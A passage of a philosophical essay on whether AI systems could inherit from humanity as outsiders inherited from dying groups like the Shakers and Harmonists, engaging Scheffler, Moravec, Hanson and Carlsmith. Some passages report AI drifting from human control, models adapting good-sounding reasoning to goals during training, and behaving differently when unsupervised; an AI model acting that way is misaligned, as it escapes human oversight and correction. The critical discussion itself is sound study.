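Control passed to John Duss, a former teacher at the society's school who became a trustee in 1890. Over the next few years, seventeen members accepted money and land worth more than $100,000 in total, gave up their claims and left. In 1894 the trustees transferred nearly all the society's land to a company whose shares they held on the society's behalf. Relatives of members who had died or left then sued, arguing that the society had in effect ceased to exist and that its property should return to the families of the people who had built it up.

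The relatives lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schwartz v. Duss* (1902). The Court relied on an 1836 agreement in which the members declared that they had given up their contributions permanently, and that neither members who left nor the heirs of members who died could reclaim anything. Twenty years before the agreement, the members had already destroyed the record of who had contributed what. The Court reasoned that the relatives could not have more rights than their ancestors, and that the ancestors had none to pass on. The lower courts had found that the society still existed, and the justices declined to reopen that question.

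Chief Justice Melville Fuller dissented, joined by one colleague. The eight surviving members were Duss, his wife, a 77-year-old man who could not read or speak English, and five women, two of them well over seventy. Fuller did not believe they were still the society Rapp had founded, since "to the integrity of a community, numbers are essential." He also pointed out that the founders' contracts did not say where the property should go if the society died out. He thought it should go back to the donors and their heirs, including a family whose members were said to have given three hundred years of unpaid labour between them.

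Both sides could reasonably claim to be respecting the Harmonists' wishes. The members had clearly wanted to keep their relatives from taking the property. But they wanted this so that the community could go on, and it is hard to believe they would have been happy for the last few members to dispose of everything. They could not enforce their wishes themselves, and it was judges who had never belonged to the society who did so, more than sixty years after the agreement.

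The relatives also accused Duss of living in luxury while the old and sick members got only the bare necessities. No court upheld this charge, and the U.S. Supreme Court set the accusations aside because they did not affect the legal question. The relatives also had their own interest in the case. Still, people outside the group were able to take the matter to court.

The society dissolved in 1905. It sold much of its land to the American Bridge Company, which enlarged the town and renamed it Ambridge, according to the museum at Old Economy Village. A further dispute followed over the remaining assets. Relatives had already persuaded a court that the society was not a charity, so the state of Pennsylvania could not automatically take its assets, PA Museums' *Old Economy Village* explains. A 1916 agreement gave the state half of the remaining money, which it put into a preservation fund, ExplorePAHistory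 reports. The state also received the last six acres of the village. Communa's *Bulletin #67* (2020), a newsletter on communal living, says that Duss had seized the society's personal property and financial resources.

Visitors can still see seventeen buildings that the Harmonists put up between 1824 and 1831, on six acres of an estate that once covered about 3,000 acres. Only a small part of the village survived for people who valued it as a memorial to Christian fellowship, and a bridge company had no use for the rest as a memorial.

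### If no humans remained

Suppose that everyone stops having children and AI systems carry on. In the branching model, the average number of children falls from two to zero, and *q* becomes 1 for every family line at once. Siblings could not continue a celibate's family line, as they could for the Shakers, because they would be childless too. The result would be the same in a slower ending where people had one child each on average, because the equation would become q = e^(q − 1), whose only solution is 1.

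The closest surviving relatives of the last humans would then be chimpanzees and bonobos, which would still carry the many genes they share with us but none of the distinctively human ones. The machines might store human DNA in freezers or as data. That would preserve information about our genes, much as Carpenter's catalogue preserves information about the Shakers, but nobody would descend from it. If the machines used the DNA to make new people, humanity would not have ended. Even if we call AIs our descendants, they could not absorb us as modern humans absorbed some of the Neanderthals, because that required having children together.

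The last people would also grow old with no younger humans to look after them. Shiller expects them to have artificial company, but they would need artificial nurses too, and would have no younger relatives to check on their care.

Work and property could still pass to AI, because neither depends on having children. "Simple Gifts" would survive if AI systems kept a recording, and would still be part of a living musical tradition if they had some reason to play it. Houses, farms and libraries would last as long as AI systems maintained them. The last humans could leave instructions, as the Harmonists did, but no human court would enforce them and no relatives could object. What survived would depend on the AI systems' goals and on what they could use.

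## How members of a dying group can still see a future for what they value

Sister June Carpenter spent years on the catalogue of the Shakers' library, and she could expect people to go on using it after the last Shaker had died. The last humans could not expect any person to use their work after they were gone. They might be healthy and free and still find that much of what they did had lost its point.

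The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues in *The Afterlife* that this is roughly what would happen. Scheffler, who doesn't believe in life after death, uses "collective afterlife" to mean the continued life of other human beings after one's own death. People seldom think about it because they take it for granted, but he claims that much of what they care about depends on it.

### Doomsday and infertility

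Scheffler first describes a doomsday scenario in which you live to a normal age, but an asteroid destroys the earth thirty days after your death. Few people would be indifferent to this, even though the asteroid can't hurt them, and Scheffler expects many of us to lose interest in much of what we do. His main example is cancer research. A cure may be a long way off, and most of its value lies in the many people it would help over the years. Researchers work on it cheerfully even though they may well die before anyone finds it, but many would probably stop if they knew that everyone else would die shortly after them. He thinks the same of political reform, new buildings and raising children, and perhaps of novels and scholarship, which people write with future readers in mind.

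But in this scenario everyone you love also dies suddenly, which would be horrifying even if the rest of humanity survived. To set this aside, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early in this infertility scenario. James imagines rising suicide, constant headaches and such apathy that the British government opens "national porn shops" to keep people interested in sex, in case fertility returns. Scheffler doesn't need every detail to be right. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

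Scheffler contrasts this with the fact that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, which hardly troubles anyone. In the infertility scenario the same people die at the same ages, and the only difference is that no new people arrive. If we would find that catastrophic, then in one respect the existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival. Scheffler allows that some things would still matter, including friendship and relief from severe pain. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly board wouldn't become pointless either, because nobody thought the hotel really mattered in the first place.

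The peaceful succession that Shiller defends resembles the infertility scenario, except that people would choose it and would leave AI systems behind. Choice might help, since someone who freely decides not to have children has presumably accepted having none. But each person decides only for themselves, and a scientist who never wanted children may still have counted on other people's children.

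### What a community does for its members

Scheffler thinks that death, besides ending people's lives, stops them from looking after what they value and makes the future look like a place where they would be strangers. Friends and relatives who outlive them help with both problems, and make the future "more like a party one had to leave early." Traditions and communities do something similar on a larger scale. A tradition pools the efforts of many generations to preserve things that no one could preserve alone. A community or nation lets its members imagine that, if they could come back, they would still be "socially at home in the world."

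When a group ends, its members lose this connection with the future. Imagine two Parsis in the last generation of their community, one of whom researches cancer while the other teaches Zoroastrian prayers. The researcher's work still has a point, because other people will get cancer. The teacher's work loses most of its point, though scholars may study the prayers and relatives who married out may remember a few. If humanity were in its last generation, the researcher's work would lose most of its point too, and there would be no later scholars to study the prayers. On Scheffler's account, then, the end of a group is a real loss to its members, but it removes only part of the future they were relying on.

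### Is it only our own people who matter?

The political theorist Avner de-Shalit would say that a group's ending removes nearly all of the future its members can see for what they value. His 1995 book *Why Posterity Matters* develops the idea of a "transgenerational community", which links people now living with those who will belong to their community later. In *Future generations, obligations to* (1998), he also suggests that our duties to posterity are most plausibly based on a sense of community that stretches into the future.

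Westerink's (2020) master's thesis at Leiden University, *Motivating future-oriented actions*, reconstructs de-Shalit's account of the psychology behind this view. On this account, what makes us the same people in ten years' time is that we still have similar intentions and desires. If later members of our community share our intentions and values, something of us continues in them after we die. The community's survival makes death easier to face, because what troubles us most about death is that our ideas and values will end. This comfort weakens as later generations grow less like us.

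If de-Shalit is right, the end of a group is already almost as bad for its members as the end of humanity would be. A committed Shaker would get little comfort from the survival of eight billion non-Shakers. The two kinds of ending would then be more alike, but only because the endings of groups are worse than they looked. The argument from precedent assumes that these endings involved no grave loss, so a successionist who uses de-Shalit to answer the disanalogy argument gives up those precedents.

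Scheffler has two reasons for thinking that people care about more than their own community. Cancer researchers would lose heart in the doomsday scenario, although their work has nothing to do with loyalty to a group. The infertility scenario would horrify people even though none of their loved ones would die early. Westerink finds neither reason sufficient. Only some people do work like cancer research, so we can learn little about everyone else from their reaction. Since universal infertility would end every community along with humanity, people in that scenario might be grieving only for their own community.

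This second criticism seems right. To find out which loss matters, we need a case in which one's own community ends but the rest of humanity survives.

### A doomed community and its rival

Westerink proposes such a case, in which the world contains only two communities. They have sometimes been rivals and sometimes lived in peace. A meteorite is about to destroy the first, but the second may survive if the first warns it to flee. Do the people of the doomed community have a reason to prefer that their rivals live on?

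Westerink expects most people to answer yes, because all human beings have much in common. They feel similar emotions, reason, use complex language, become attached to people and ideas, and disapprove of killing and treachery. So even a rival community would continue part of what the doomed one valued. Westerink adds that we may overlook our concern for humanity as a whole because its survival has always seemed safe, which leaves us free to worry about which kind of people will inherit the world.

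Westerink's answer is a guess, as nobody has put the question to a sample of people. The guess is plausible, but the case is flawed because the rivals are living people whom a meteorite might kill. The first community would lose nothing by warning them, so ordinary decency is enough reason to do it. We can avoid this problem by supposing that both communities are infertile and will die out peacefully, and that the first discovers a cure that works only on the second. Most people would probably still hand it over, but they might do so out of kindness to neighbours who want children. It is harder to say whether the thought of those children would give them much comfort about their own community's end.

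Mark Johnston, in a 2014 review of Scheffler's lectures for Boston Review, makes the choice much harder. He imagines that your tribe is half of humanity and has become infertile. If your tribe dies now, the other half will repopulate the earth and humanity will last for some extra generations. If you save your tribe, its members will live out their lives, but humanity will end sooner. Johnston doesn't know what he would choose, but he knows that some people would find the destruction of their tribe more demoralising than the later destruction of humankind. However, saving humanity here means sacrificing everyone you know, so refusing may show only love for the living. Johnston also doubts that such far-fetched cases can measure our deepest values.

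Roman Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, is closer to de-Shalit. He thinks that if our culture died out and another took its place, this would look very much like doomsday to us. In 1961 the political thinker Hans Morgenthau warned that nuclear war would destroy the meaning of people's lives by breaking the chain of generations. Altshuler points out that Morgenthau didn't consider how much better things would be if foreigners later resettled the United States. But Altshuler thinks that cultures usually merge gradually, and that people can live meaningfully through such a change because they can contribute to the newcomers' lives. On this view, the end of the Huguenots would be easy to accept and the end of an isolated people much harder, even though other humans survived in both cases.

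An example in Avram Hiller's *Valuing the “Afterlife”* (2023) suggests how de-Shalit and Scheffler could both be partly right. A traveller sets out across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing either the apples or the oranges would do little harm, but losing both would be fatal. Hiller uses this against Scheffler's claim that future people matter more to us than our own survival. He suggests that if we were going to live indefinitely, we might not mind so much that nobody would come after us. The infertility scenario is so bad because we would die and nobody would come after us.

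Perhaps the survival of either one's community or the rest of humanity is enough to give a person a future to care about. If so, members of a dying group might bear its end quite well without caring any less about it. We could not then infer from their composure that people would be as calm about the end of humanity, which would leave nobody at all.

### What the Shakers said about their own ending

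In 1988 Eldress Bertha Lindsay, then 91, was one of two sisters left at the Shaker village in Canterbury, New Hampshire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vanishing Shakers Leave Lasting Legacy*, she called it "very sad for our community to die after all these years", but added that it fulfilled a prophecy by Mother Ann, the Shakers' founder. Lindsay took comfort in seeing the decline as part of a religious story, and that comfort did not depend on what outsiders did afterwards.

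The Conversation's *Why the legacy of Shakers will endure* reports that the Canterbury Shakers felt strongly that the church should die out, and insisted that membership had closed in 1965. Sabbathday Lake, the other surviving village, continued to accept converts. De-Shalit's view that a community continues us only so far as its later members share our values may explain why the Canterbury Shakers did not put their community's survival first. They may have doubted that newcomers would be Shakers in the sense that mattered to them.

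Collectors paid so much attention to Shaker furniture that Sister Mildred Barker, a spokeswoman for the Sabbathday Lake Shakers in the 1980s, joked, "I almost expect to be remembered as a chair or a table," according to HistoryNet. Her remark illustrates a weakness in the idea that outsiders carry on what a group valued. Outsiders choose what appeals to them, and most were more interested in the Shakers' furniture than in their faith.

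The Shakers also expect to live on themselves after death. They believe that when a Shaker dies, the spirit of another Shaker comes to take the soul to heaven. Brother Arnold Hadd told the Sun Journal that Sister Mildred came for Sister Frances Carr when she died in 2017. "When we go home, there's always somebody who comes for us," he said.

Scheffler's argument is mainly about people who do not believe in a personal afterlife. He even worries that this belief could reconcile people too easily to the disappearance of life on earth. So the Shakers' calm is poor evidence about how secular people would face the end of humanity, or even the end of their own community. Secular successionists might cite the Shakers as a precedent, but they do not offer the last humans a heaven where they will meet their friends.

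### Would the last generation despair?

Several philosophers doubt that the last generation would be as miserable as James imagines. Johnston lists many pleasures that need no future, including food, music, conversation and time with friends. He also argues against the general claim that a life has value only if valuable human lives come after it. If that were true, the last generation's lives would lack value because nobody would come after them. Their parents' lives would then lack value too, because no valuable lives would follow, and so on back through every earlier generation. Since humanity will end some day, nobody's life would ever have had any value. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which can pay its investors only as long as new ones keep joining.

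Scheffler thinks people need humanity to survive for a long and indefinite time after their own deaths, though not necessarily forever. He admits that he can't quite give a reason for this. His conjecture is about people's confidence in what they do, and he leaves open whether those who lost that confidence would be making a mistake, except in the case of cancer research, where he thinks they would not be.

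Johnston's argument shows that the last humans could live worthwhile lives, but not that they would have as much to do. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, notes that someone can believe a piece of work is valuable and still be unable to face the effort of producing it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had objected to Scheffler that artists would still find it satisfying to make great paintings with doomsday approaching. Altshuler imagines Frankfurt stranded with a quill and a scroll on an island that will sink soon after his death, and suspects that most people in that position would not write a reply to Scheffler.

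Even so, if no more people are coming, ending cancer research would leave no patient worse off, because nobody will need a cure for the cancers those people would have had. Researchers would lose their reason to go to work, but a successionist could treat that loss as one of the small sacrifices that Shiller's principle calls for.

A second objection is that fear and sympathy may explain the despair. Hiller points out that the people in James's novel hoard goods because they know no younger generation will look after them, and that this is part of why their society breaks down. In Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film of the book, a child is finally born but the fighting continues, so the lack of children may not have been its main cause. In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* (2015), Michael Cholbi suggests that our distress at the thought of extinction may be sympathy for the last people, who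 would watch their loved ones die and their projects fail. If fear and sympathy are the whole explanation, a comfortable ending would be much less distressing.

Scheffler considers whether the end of humanity would trouble people only because of its effect on care for the old. He accepts that the youngest people would have nobody to provide food or medicine in their old age, and that they might respond by doing less for their own elders, who would then do less for theirs. But he also imagines that caregiver robots look after the last generation. If care were the whole explanation, people with such robots should be able to contemplate the end of humanity as calmly as they contemplate their own deaths, and Scheffler finds this "incredible".

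Many readers will share Scheffler's reaction, but he offers no argument here that would persuade someone who thinks comfortable people would take the news calmly.

People might get used to the prospect of human extinction if they grew up with it, but Scheffler doubts this. In James's novel, people grow up expecting humanity to continue and then find out that it won't. Scheffler agrees that this shock would have a large effect, but he thinks people who had always known they were the last would more likely never have gained confidence in the value of their activities.

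Altshuler's work gives some reason to be more hopeful than that, although he largely accepts the afterlife conjecture. He argues that people adapt to knowing they will die by taking up projects that fit into a lifetime or that others can continue. By the same reasoning, people who had always known that nobody would come after them might choose projects they could finish. Altshuler's own example is protecting the African rhino from humans, which becomes more attractive in the infertility scenario because it has a clear end. And if humanity dwindled over five centuries, people would have many generations to adapt. The Shakers adapted to having no children of their own, but they never had to adapt to having no successors of any kind.

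### Could AI provide the future that people want?

In *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby asks how much our successors could differ from humans and still console us. She observes that Scheffler considered caregiver robots and didn't think they would be enough. But he introduced these robots to remove the fear of a neglected old age, and did not suggest that they would have lives of their own or care about what humans had left behind.

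Scheffler gives his view of real successors in a footnote. He imagines that humans are about to disappear and that a new species of nonhuman persons will appear at the same moment. He distinguishes three things that might matter to us: that there are persons of some kind, that there are human beings, or that there are people who share our values and continue our traditions. If the last is what matters, he writes, "Nonhuman persons with our values might do just as well." He himself thinks that the survival of humans matters to us in a way that the other two don't fully capture. The new species might provide "some consolation", depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts that we would feel at home in its future.

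De-Shalit's account may leave more room for AI successors than Scheffler's. If we continue in those who share our intentions and values, an AI that sincerely kept the Shaker faith could do more to continue the Shakers than a person who collects their chairs. Someone who cares mostly about a set of ideas might therefore accept a machine as a successor more readily than someone who cares about humanity in general. This assumes that machines can have values in the required sense. On Altshuler's account they would also need experiences, because he holds that the traces we leave continue us only when they give rise to further experiences in somebody else.

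AI would also suit some projects better than others. A novelist might be content with artificial readers, but a cancer researcher could not pass the work on to machines, because machines don't get cancer. Altshuler draws on Simone de Beauvoir, the French existentialist, who thought that whatever we make is a "point of departure" that other people are free to build on or ignore. An engineer builds a bridge in the hope that others will use it. Altshuler thinks that even a human future would do nothing for the meaning of our lives if its people neither cared about our projects nor needed them. Very capable machines might well have no use for our bridges, and then their contribution to the meaning of our lives would depend on whether they took an interest in our projects.

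## Whether AI systems could inherit from humanity as humanity inherited from its groups

According to the disanalogy argument, nobody would be left to inherit from humanity. A successionist can reply that AI systems would be left. People build these systems and train them on human writing, so they already carry a good deal of human culture. One AI researcher gave a Vox reporter a short version of this reply, saying that the human spirit would in some sense live on in AIs.

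The example of the Shakers strengthens the reply. Most of the outsiders who now sing their songs and run their farm are not related to them. If the end of the Shakers was acceptable anyway, an heir does not have to be a blood relative, and we can't rule out AI as an heir merely because it has no human parents.

### Moravec's "mind children"

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known name in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Humans, he wrote, pass on genes to their children, and pass on knowledge and customs through nervous systems, libraries and, increasingly, computers. This second inheritance still needs living people to keep it going, but Moravec expected machines to take over more and more of that work until they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture could then continue without human biology. Moravec welcomed this future, in which he described the human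 race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

Robots appealed to Hans Moravec as heirs partly because he thought biological children make rather poor heirs to a mind. A person's genes usually survive in relatives, but much of what the person learned over a lifetime dies with them. In a 1995 interview with Wired, excerpted in Elon University's *Superhumanism*, he said that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. He also thought robots were much more likely than our biological children to resurrect us.

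The comparison with children is circular because it assumes that robots would continue humanity in the same sense that children do. When parents die and their children live on, humanity continues because the children are human.

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, used the phrase "worthy successor" three decades before Faggella's symposium, but the future he describes begins more gently than the phrase suggests, with a long and comfortable retirement for the human race. By about 2050 robots do nearly all the work. Taxes on robot companies pay for pensions, and the retirement age falls gradually towards birth. The robots are built to enjoy serving people and to obey laws that protect human rights. Humans stay in charge because only they can vote and because companies need them as customers.

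Moravec also imagines robot companies that have moved into space and lost touch with Earth, and his own account of them gives a reason to doubt that human values would outlast humans. The companies' built-in laws rarely apply there, and matter less and less as the companies redesign themselves "without direction from human voters." Something like natural selection then shapes their principles. After a peaceful succession, every AI would be in this position, because no human voters or customers would remain.

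Moravec is still hopeful, because he expects very long-lived machines to find that honesty benefits them when other machines will forever remember who cheated. But this is a reason to treat trading partners well, and extinct humans have nothing to trade. A machine might keep a promise to the dead in order to look reliable to other machines. That motive would help somewhat, but I would not want to rely on it to protect a human inheritance for thousands of years.

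The idea still has followers in Silicon Valley. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) retells an AI researcher's story of a dinner party there. The host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their minds instead. This differs from Moravec's hope for artificial progeny, since someone who expects to be uploaded is not planning to leave anything to an heir.

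### Hanson's "descendants"

Robin Hanson's 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* borrows Moravec's phrase "mind children" and argues against people who fear that AI will kill everyone. Hanson complains that they talk about AIs as if they were invading aliens, and says AIs are instead "literally our descendants."

Hanson's argument depends on an unusual definition of "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. He says these were mostly in DNA for billions of years, but in humans they have been mostly in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. Developers want AIs that fit into our world, so they are giving them human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, and a liking for music and liberty. AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these on, so AIs will carry our genes, in Hanson's sense, and will be our descendants.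 He adds that natural selection promotes instincts to favour one's descendants, even very strange descendants, and that an instinct to fight AIs is therefore a huge evolutionary mistake.

Hanson compares AI with the settlement of space. Someone might want to stop anybody from leaving Earth because people in space would one day outnumber the people here and might kill them. He thinks this is confused, because no space people exist yet, and when they do they will be our descendants too.

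On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson confuses genetic and cultural inheritance. Machines will inherit our memes, or units of culture, but not our DNA. People who protest against AI are therefore not making an evolutionary mistake, because they are siding with their own lineage against a competing one.

This objection seems right, and it can be taken further. Natural selection gave people parental instincts because parents who looked after their children left more copies of their DNA. It did not give teachers similar instincts toward their pupils, who are their cultural descendants but not their genetic ones. So Hanson's claim about instincts is true of genetic descendants, while his claim about AIs is true only of cultural ones. Even if both claims were true of the same kind of descendant, they would not establish what we should do. Contraception is a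 huge evolutionary mistake by the same standard, but few people think that makes it wrong.

The example of space settlers doesn't show that AI systems could be humanity's heirs either. Nobody doubts that the settlers would be our heirs, because they would have human parents and human bodies and would inherit from us both biologically and culturally. AI systems inherit from us only culturally.

But cultural descent is a real kind of inheritance. On Memetics also argues that ideas and genes compete for the same resources, and that some ideas spread by keeping the people who hold them from having children. The Shakers' celibate faith, which spread through converts, is an extreme case. If humanity dwindled through low fertility while AI systems learned from its books, human culture would affect the whole species roughly as Shaker belief affected a few thousand people. Calling the AIs "descendants"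 does not settle whether that would be a loss, because we also need to know what they would inherit.

### Would human heirs do any better?

Hanson's second claim is that human values would soon drift beyond recognition even without AI. If he is right, AI would not have to keep our values very faithfully to keep them as well as our great-grandchildren would. He suggests that a decade could bring as much cultural change as a thousand years would at present rates. When readers told him they worried much more about AIs, because future humans would still share more of what we value, he replied on Overcoming Bias that they couldn't really explain why.

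The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, points out that Hanson makes two separate arguments. One is that AIs will be more like us than his opponents expect, and the other is that future humans will be less like us. Either would narrow the gap between AI heirs and human heirs, but they have very different consequences.

Hanson relies on developers training AIs to fill human roles, and on law and social pressure then keeping the AIs in line, as they do people. Carlsmith doubts that this is enough, because an AI could fit smoothly into the human economy without having values much like ours, just as an employee can be good at a job without caring about the company. Law also may not protect humans once AIs hold most of the hard power.

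On the second point, Carlsmith grants Hanson's forecast for the sake of argument. Suppose human values would drift until our descendants built a world worthless from our point of view. This is no reason to be relaxed about AI, because it doesn't show that AI systems would have good values. If we care whether the future is any good, we should try harder to influence the values of future *humans* as well.

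Hanson usually answers by asking whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us more like them. We are, but Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost any being is glad that its makers did not give it different values. If we carelessly created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad that we had not interfered. It would be better to ask whether the *Greeks* would be glad after careful thought. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then its abolition was an improvement by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. On his account, the Greeks might still be horrified by us after thinking it over. If so, it is hard to see why we should copy their lack of control.

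Carlsmith admits to some discomfort about trying to control the values of future people, and credits Hanson with noticing it. The history of small groups also partly supports Hanson, since we already tolerate a good deal of drift in values. Few descendants of the Huguenots still hold the faith that drove their ancestors into exile, and hardly anyone regards this as a disaster.

His later position answers the disanalogy argument less well. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview with Faggella, he warns that humanity is losing its capacity to adapt and that something more adaptive will probably replace the present world order. That may be so, but bacteria are extremely adaptive, and if they were all that remained, nobody would say they had inherited much from us.

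### What human heirs did not have to be taught

Hanson's readers could have given him a reason to expect more of human heirs: much of what a group values depends on needs and emotions that outsiders share, so outsiders can take it up even when they reject the group's beliefs. The people who took over the Shakers' chairs and songs already got tired backs and enjoyed music. The Huguenots' great-grandchildren went to different churches and spoke English, but they loved their children and grieved for their parents without anyone having to arrange it.

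Culture can override even a common human desire, as it did when the Shakers gave up sex, and genetic engineering might one day change the desires directly. But so far every group that ended has had heirs who started out with the same basic human desires, whereas an AI system has them only if training puts them there.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, does not think AI systems inherit human principles automatically. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that AI is "grown more than designed." Developers repeat a fairly simple optimisation step many times with a vast amount of computing power, and get a system whose overall behaviour they cannot fully explain. Because this process is so unlike the one that produced human minds, he writes, "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default". Nor can we assume that an AI will extend those principles to new situations as a person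 would.

He distinguishes goal alignment, roughly whether an AI tries to do what someone has asked, from value alignment, whether it holds to good principles when its instructions are unclear or its surroundings unfamiliar. An heir to humanity would need value alignment, since nobody would be giving it instructions.

Pachocki describes two main ways of training for alignment, each with a weakness. One rewards an AI for behaviour that fits a written set of principles. This works well on average, but it depends on training having covered the right kinds of situation. The other tries to bring out the well-behaved part of what the model learned from its training text. But later training on very hard tasks can teach the model to adapt its good-sounding thoughts to whatever achieves the goal.

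This second weakness matters a great deal for the claim that AI is our heir because it learned from our books. An AI may well pick up decent values from human writing and then lose them later in training. Pachocki reports progress, and calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he believes that no laboratory has solved the problem well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also says that future AIs must hold human values whether or not they believe humans are supervising them; once the last human had died, they would know they were unsupervised. Pachocki wants people to stay in control of the future, so he is describing a danger to humanity, but successionists would have to worry about it as a defect in an heir.

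Shiller might welcome the absence of some of this equipment, because he wants artificial minds free of the needs that make human lives go badly. But it is difficult to remove a need and keep the point of what people made to meet it, such as a chair for an aching back. *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is* (Tubalig, 2026) reports the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that the octopus is our genuine kin in a way that AI may never be. Octopuses can't read, so if Seth is right, the ability to read what we have written is not what makes a creature our kin.

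### How closely AI values match human ones

Researchers have tried to measure how near language models already are to human values. Two studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit, about matters such as work, money and relationships, into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered four actions, each expressing a different value, such as security, tradition or benevolence. Five American and five Chinese models answered the questions, and 47 Americans each answered a sample of more than a hundred. On average, people and models favoured almost exactly the same values, with a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match.

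Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. They put 150,000 queries to each model and placed the models and people on the same ten scales. By the study's measure of distance, the two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the country they most resembled.

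The results are compatible because a correlation doesn't measure how strongly anyone holds a value. Someone who rates three values at 1, 2 and 3 correlates perfectly with someone who rates them at 4, 6 and 8. Huang and colleagues also noticed that their models gave higher scores than people did. So the models seem to rank values much as people do, but hold them more strongly.

Both studies have weaknesses. Two of the models that Huang and colleagues tested had also written the answer options, so the options may have left out things that people would actually have done. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that many models vary less than any national population, but one model answering repeatedly is more like one person than like a country. Libovický (2026) warns in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* that small choices in method, such as whether a model reasons before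 it answers, can make its values look closer to human values or further from them than they are. A model can also match people's average answers without its answers being related to one another as people's are.

The evidence on stability is mixed too. Zhang and colleagues found that two older models often changed their answers when asked the same thing five times, but the task was to predict which emoji went with a tweet, which is a weak test of character. In the Reddit dilemmas, rewording the instructions changed how often models chose each value by only about 2.5 per cent. The values the models said they held were a poor guide to their choices, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41, so the models may have inherited this inconsistency from us.

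The models' similarity to one another is more worrying. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the correlation between any two models' choices was at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from 0.98 to −0.79. Small groups have benefited from the variety among people. The Friends of the Shakers has a little over a thousand members, or roughly one person in eight million, and that has been enough to help keep a village open. If all our heirs had nearly the same priorities, there might be no minority to look after what the rest found dull. Developers could deliberately build more varied AIs, but they would have to do so before humanity ended.

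### Whether the heirs could enjoy anything

People who inherited the Shakers' songs can enjoy them, but an AI could enjoy what it inherited from humanity only if it were conscious, and people disagree sharply about whether an AI can be.

Before going public in November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, listed the possibility that AI is conscious among the risks to its investors. It wrote that its efforts to treat its models well might lead it to accept more restrictions than its competitors. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, known for an essay about what it is like to be a bat, called people with such concerns "completely idiotic". According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Philosopher Thomas Nagel Rebukes AI Consciousness Claims* (2026), he thinks brains and silicon chips are so physically different that copying what a brain does would not reproduce what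 it experiences. Some philosophers defended him, and others called his certainty "bizarre".

The biologist Richard Dawkins had gone to the other extreme in May. After three days of conversation with a copy of Claude that he named Claudia, he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Conspicuous Cognition's *Are We Building Conscious AI Servants?* reports that this drew a lot of mockery. The cognitive scientist Steve Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, doubts both kinds of confidence and suspects they are often shorthand for moral attitudes to AI.

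Surveys give a rough idea of where opinion lies:

- In 2020, before ChatGPT, about 3 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that existing AI systems were conscious, and 82 per cent rejected or leaned against it, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. But 39 per cent thought that some future systems would be.
- A survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public found median estimates of 25 to 30 per cent for the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034, according to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026).
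- *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that about half of both AI practitioners and the public strongly rejected the idea that AI models can think or be conscious.

For a succession that would take a century or more, the views about future systems matter most, and these are the most divided.

*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes the science as leaning cautiously against consciousness in current systems, but many of the theories behind that verdict are incompatible, so better evidence may not settle the dispute soon. One of them, global workspace theory, holds that a mind is conscious when it makes information available to many of its parts at once. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that if this theory is correct, some existing AI agents may already be conscious. Other researchers think that consciousness depends on having a living body with an evolutionary history,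 in which case an AI heir might never have it. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argues that we can no longer dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AIs are conscious. That possibility is a reason to treat them carefully, but it is far from enough to justify leaving them the world.

Consciousness alone would not be enough either. A being might be aware of sounds and colours without anything ever feeling good or bad to it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) proposes that researchers ask directly about valence, meaning whether an AI has states that are good or bad for it, because this may be easier to investigate than consciousness. Valence is also closer to what we want to know about an heir. Nobody had to doubt that the Shakers' neighbours could enjoy things, but a successionist who is 70 per cent sure that future AIs will be conscious,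 and 80 per cent sure that conscious AIs could enjoy things, should be only 56 per cent sure of leaving the world to anyone who can enjoy it.

### An heir that feels nothing

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, consider what would survive if our successors were not conscious. They think humanity has intrinsic value and we should try to prevent its extinction. But if a ruined climate or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, they would want artificial successors to pass on that value.

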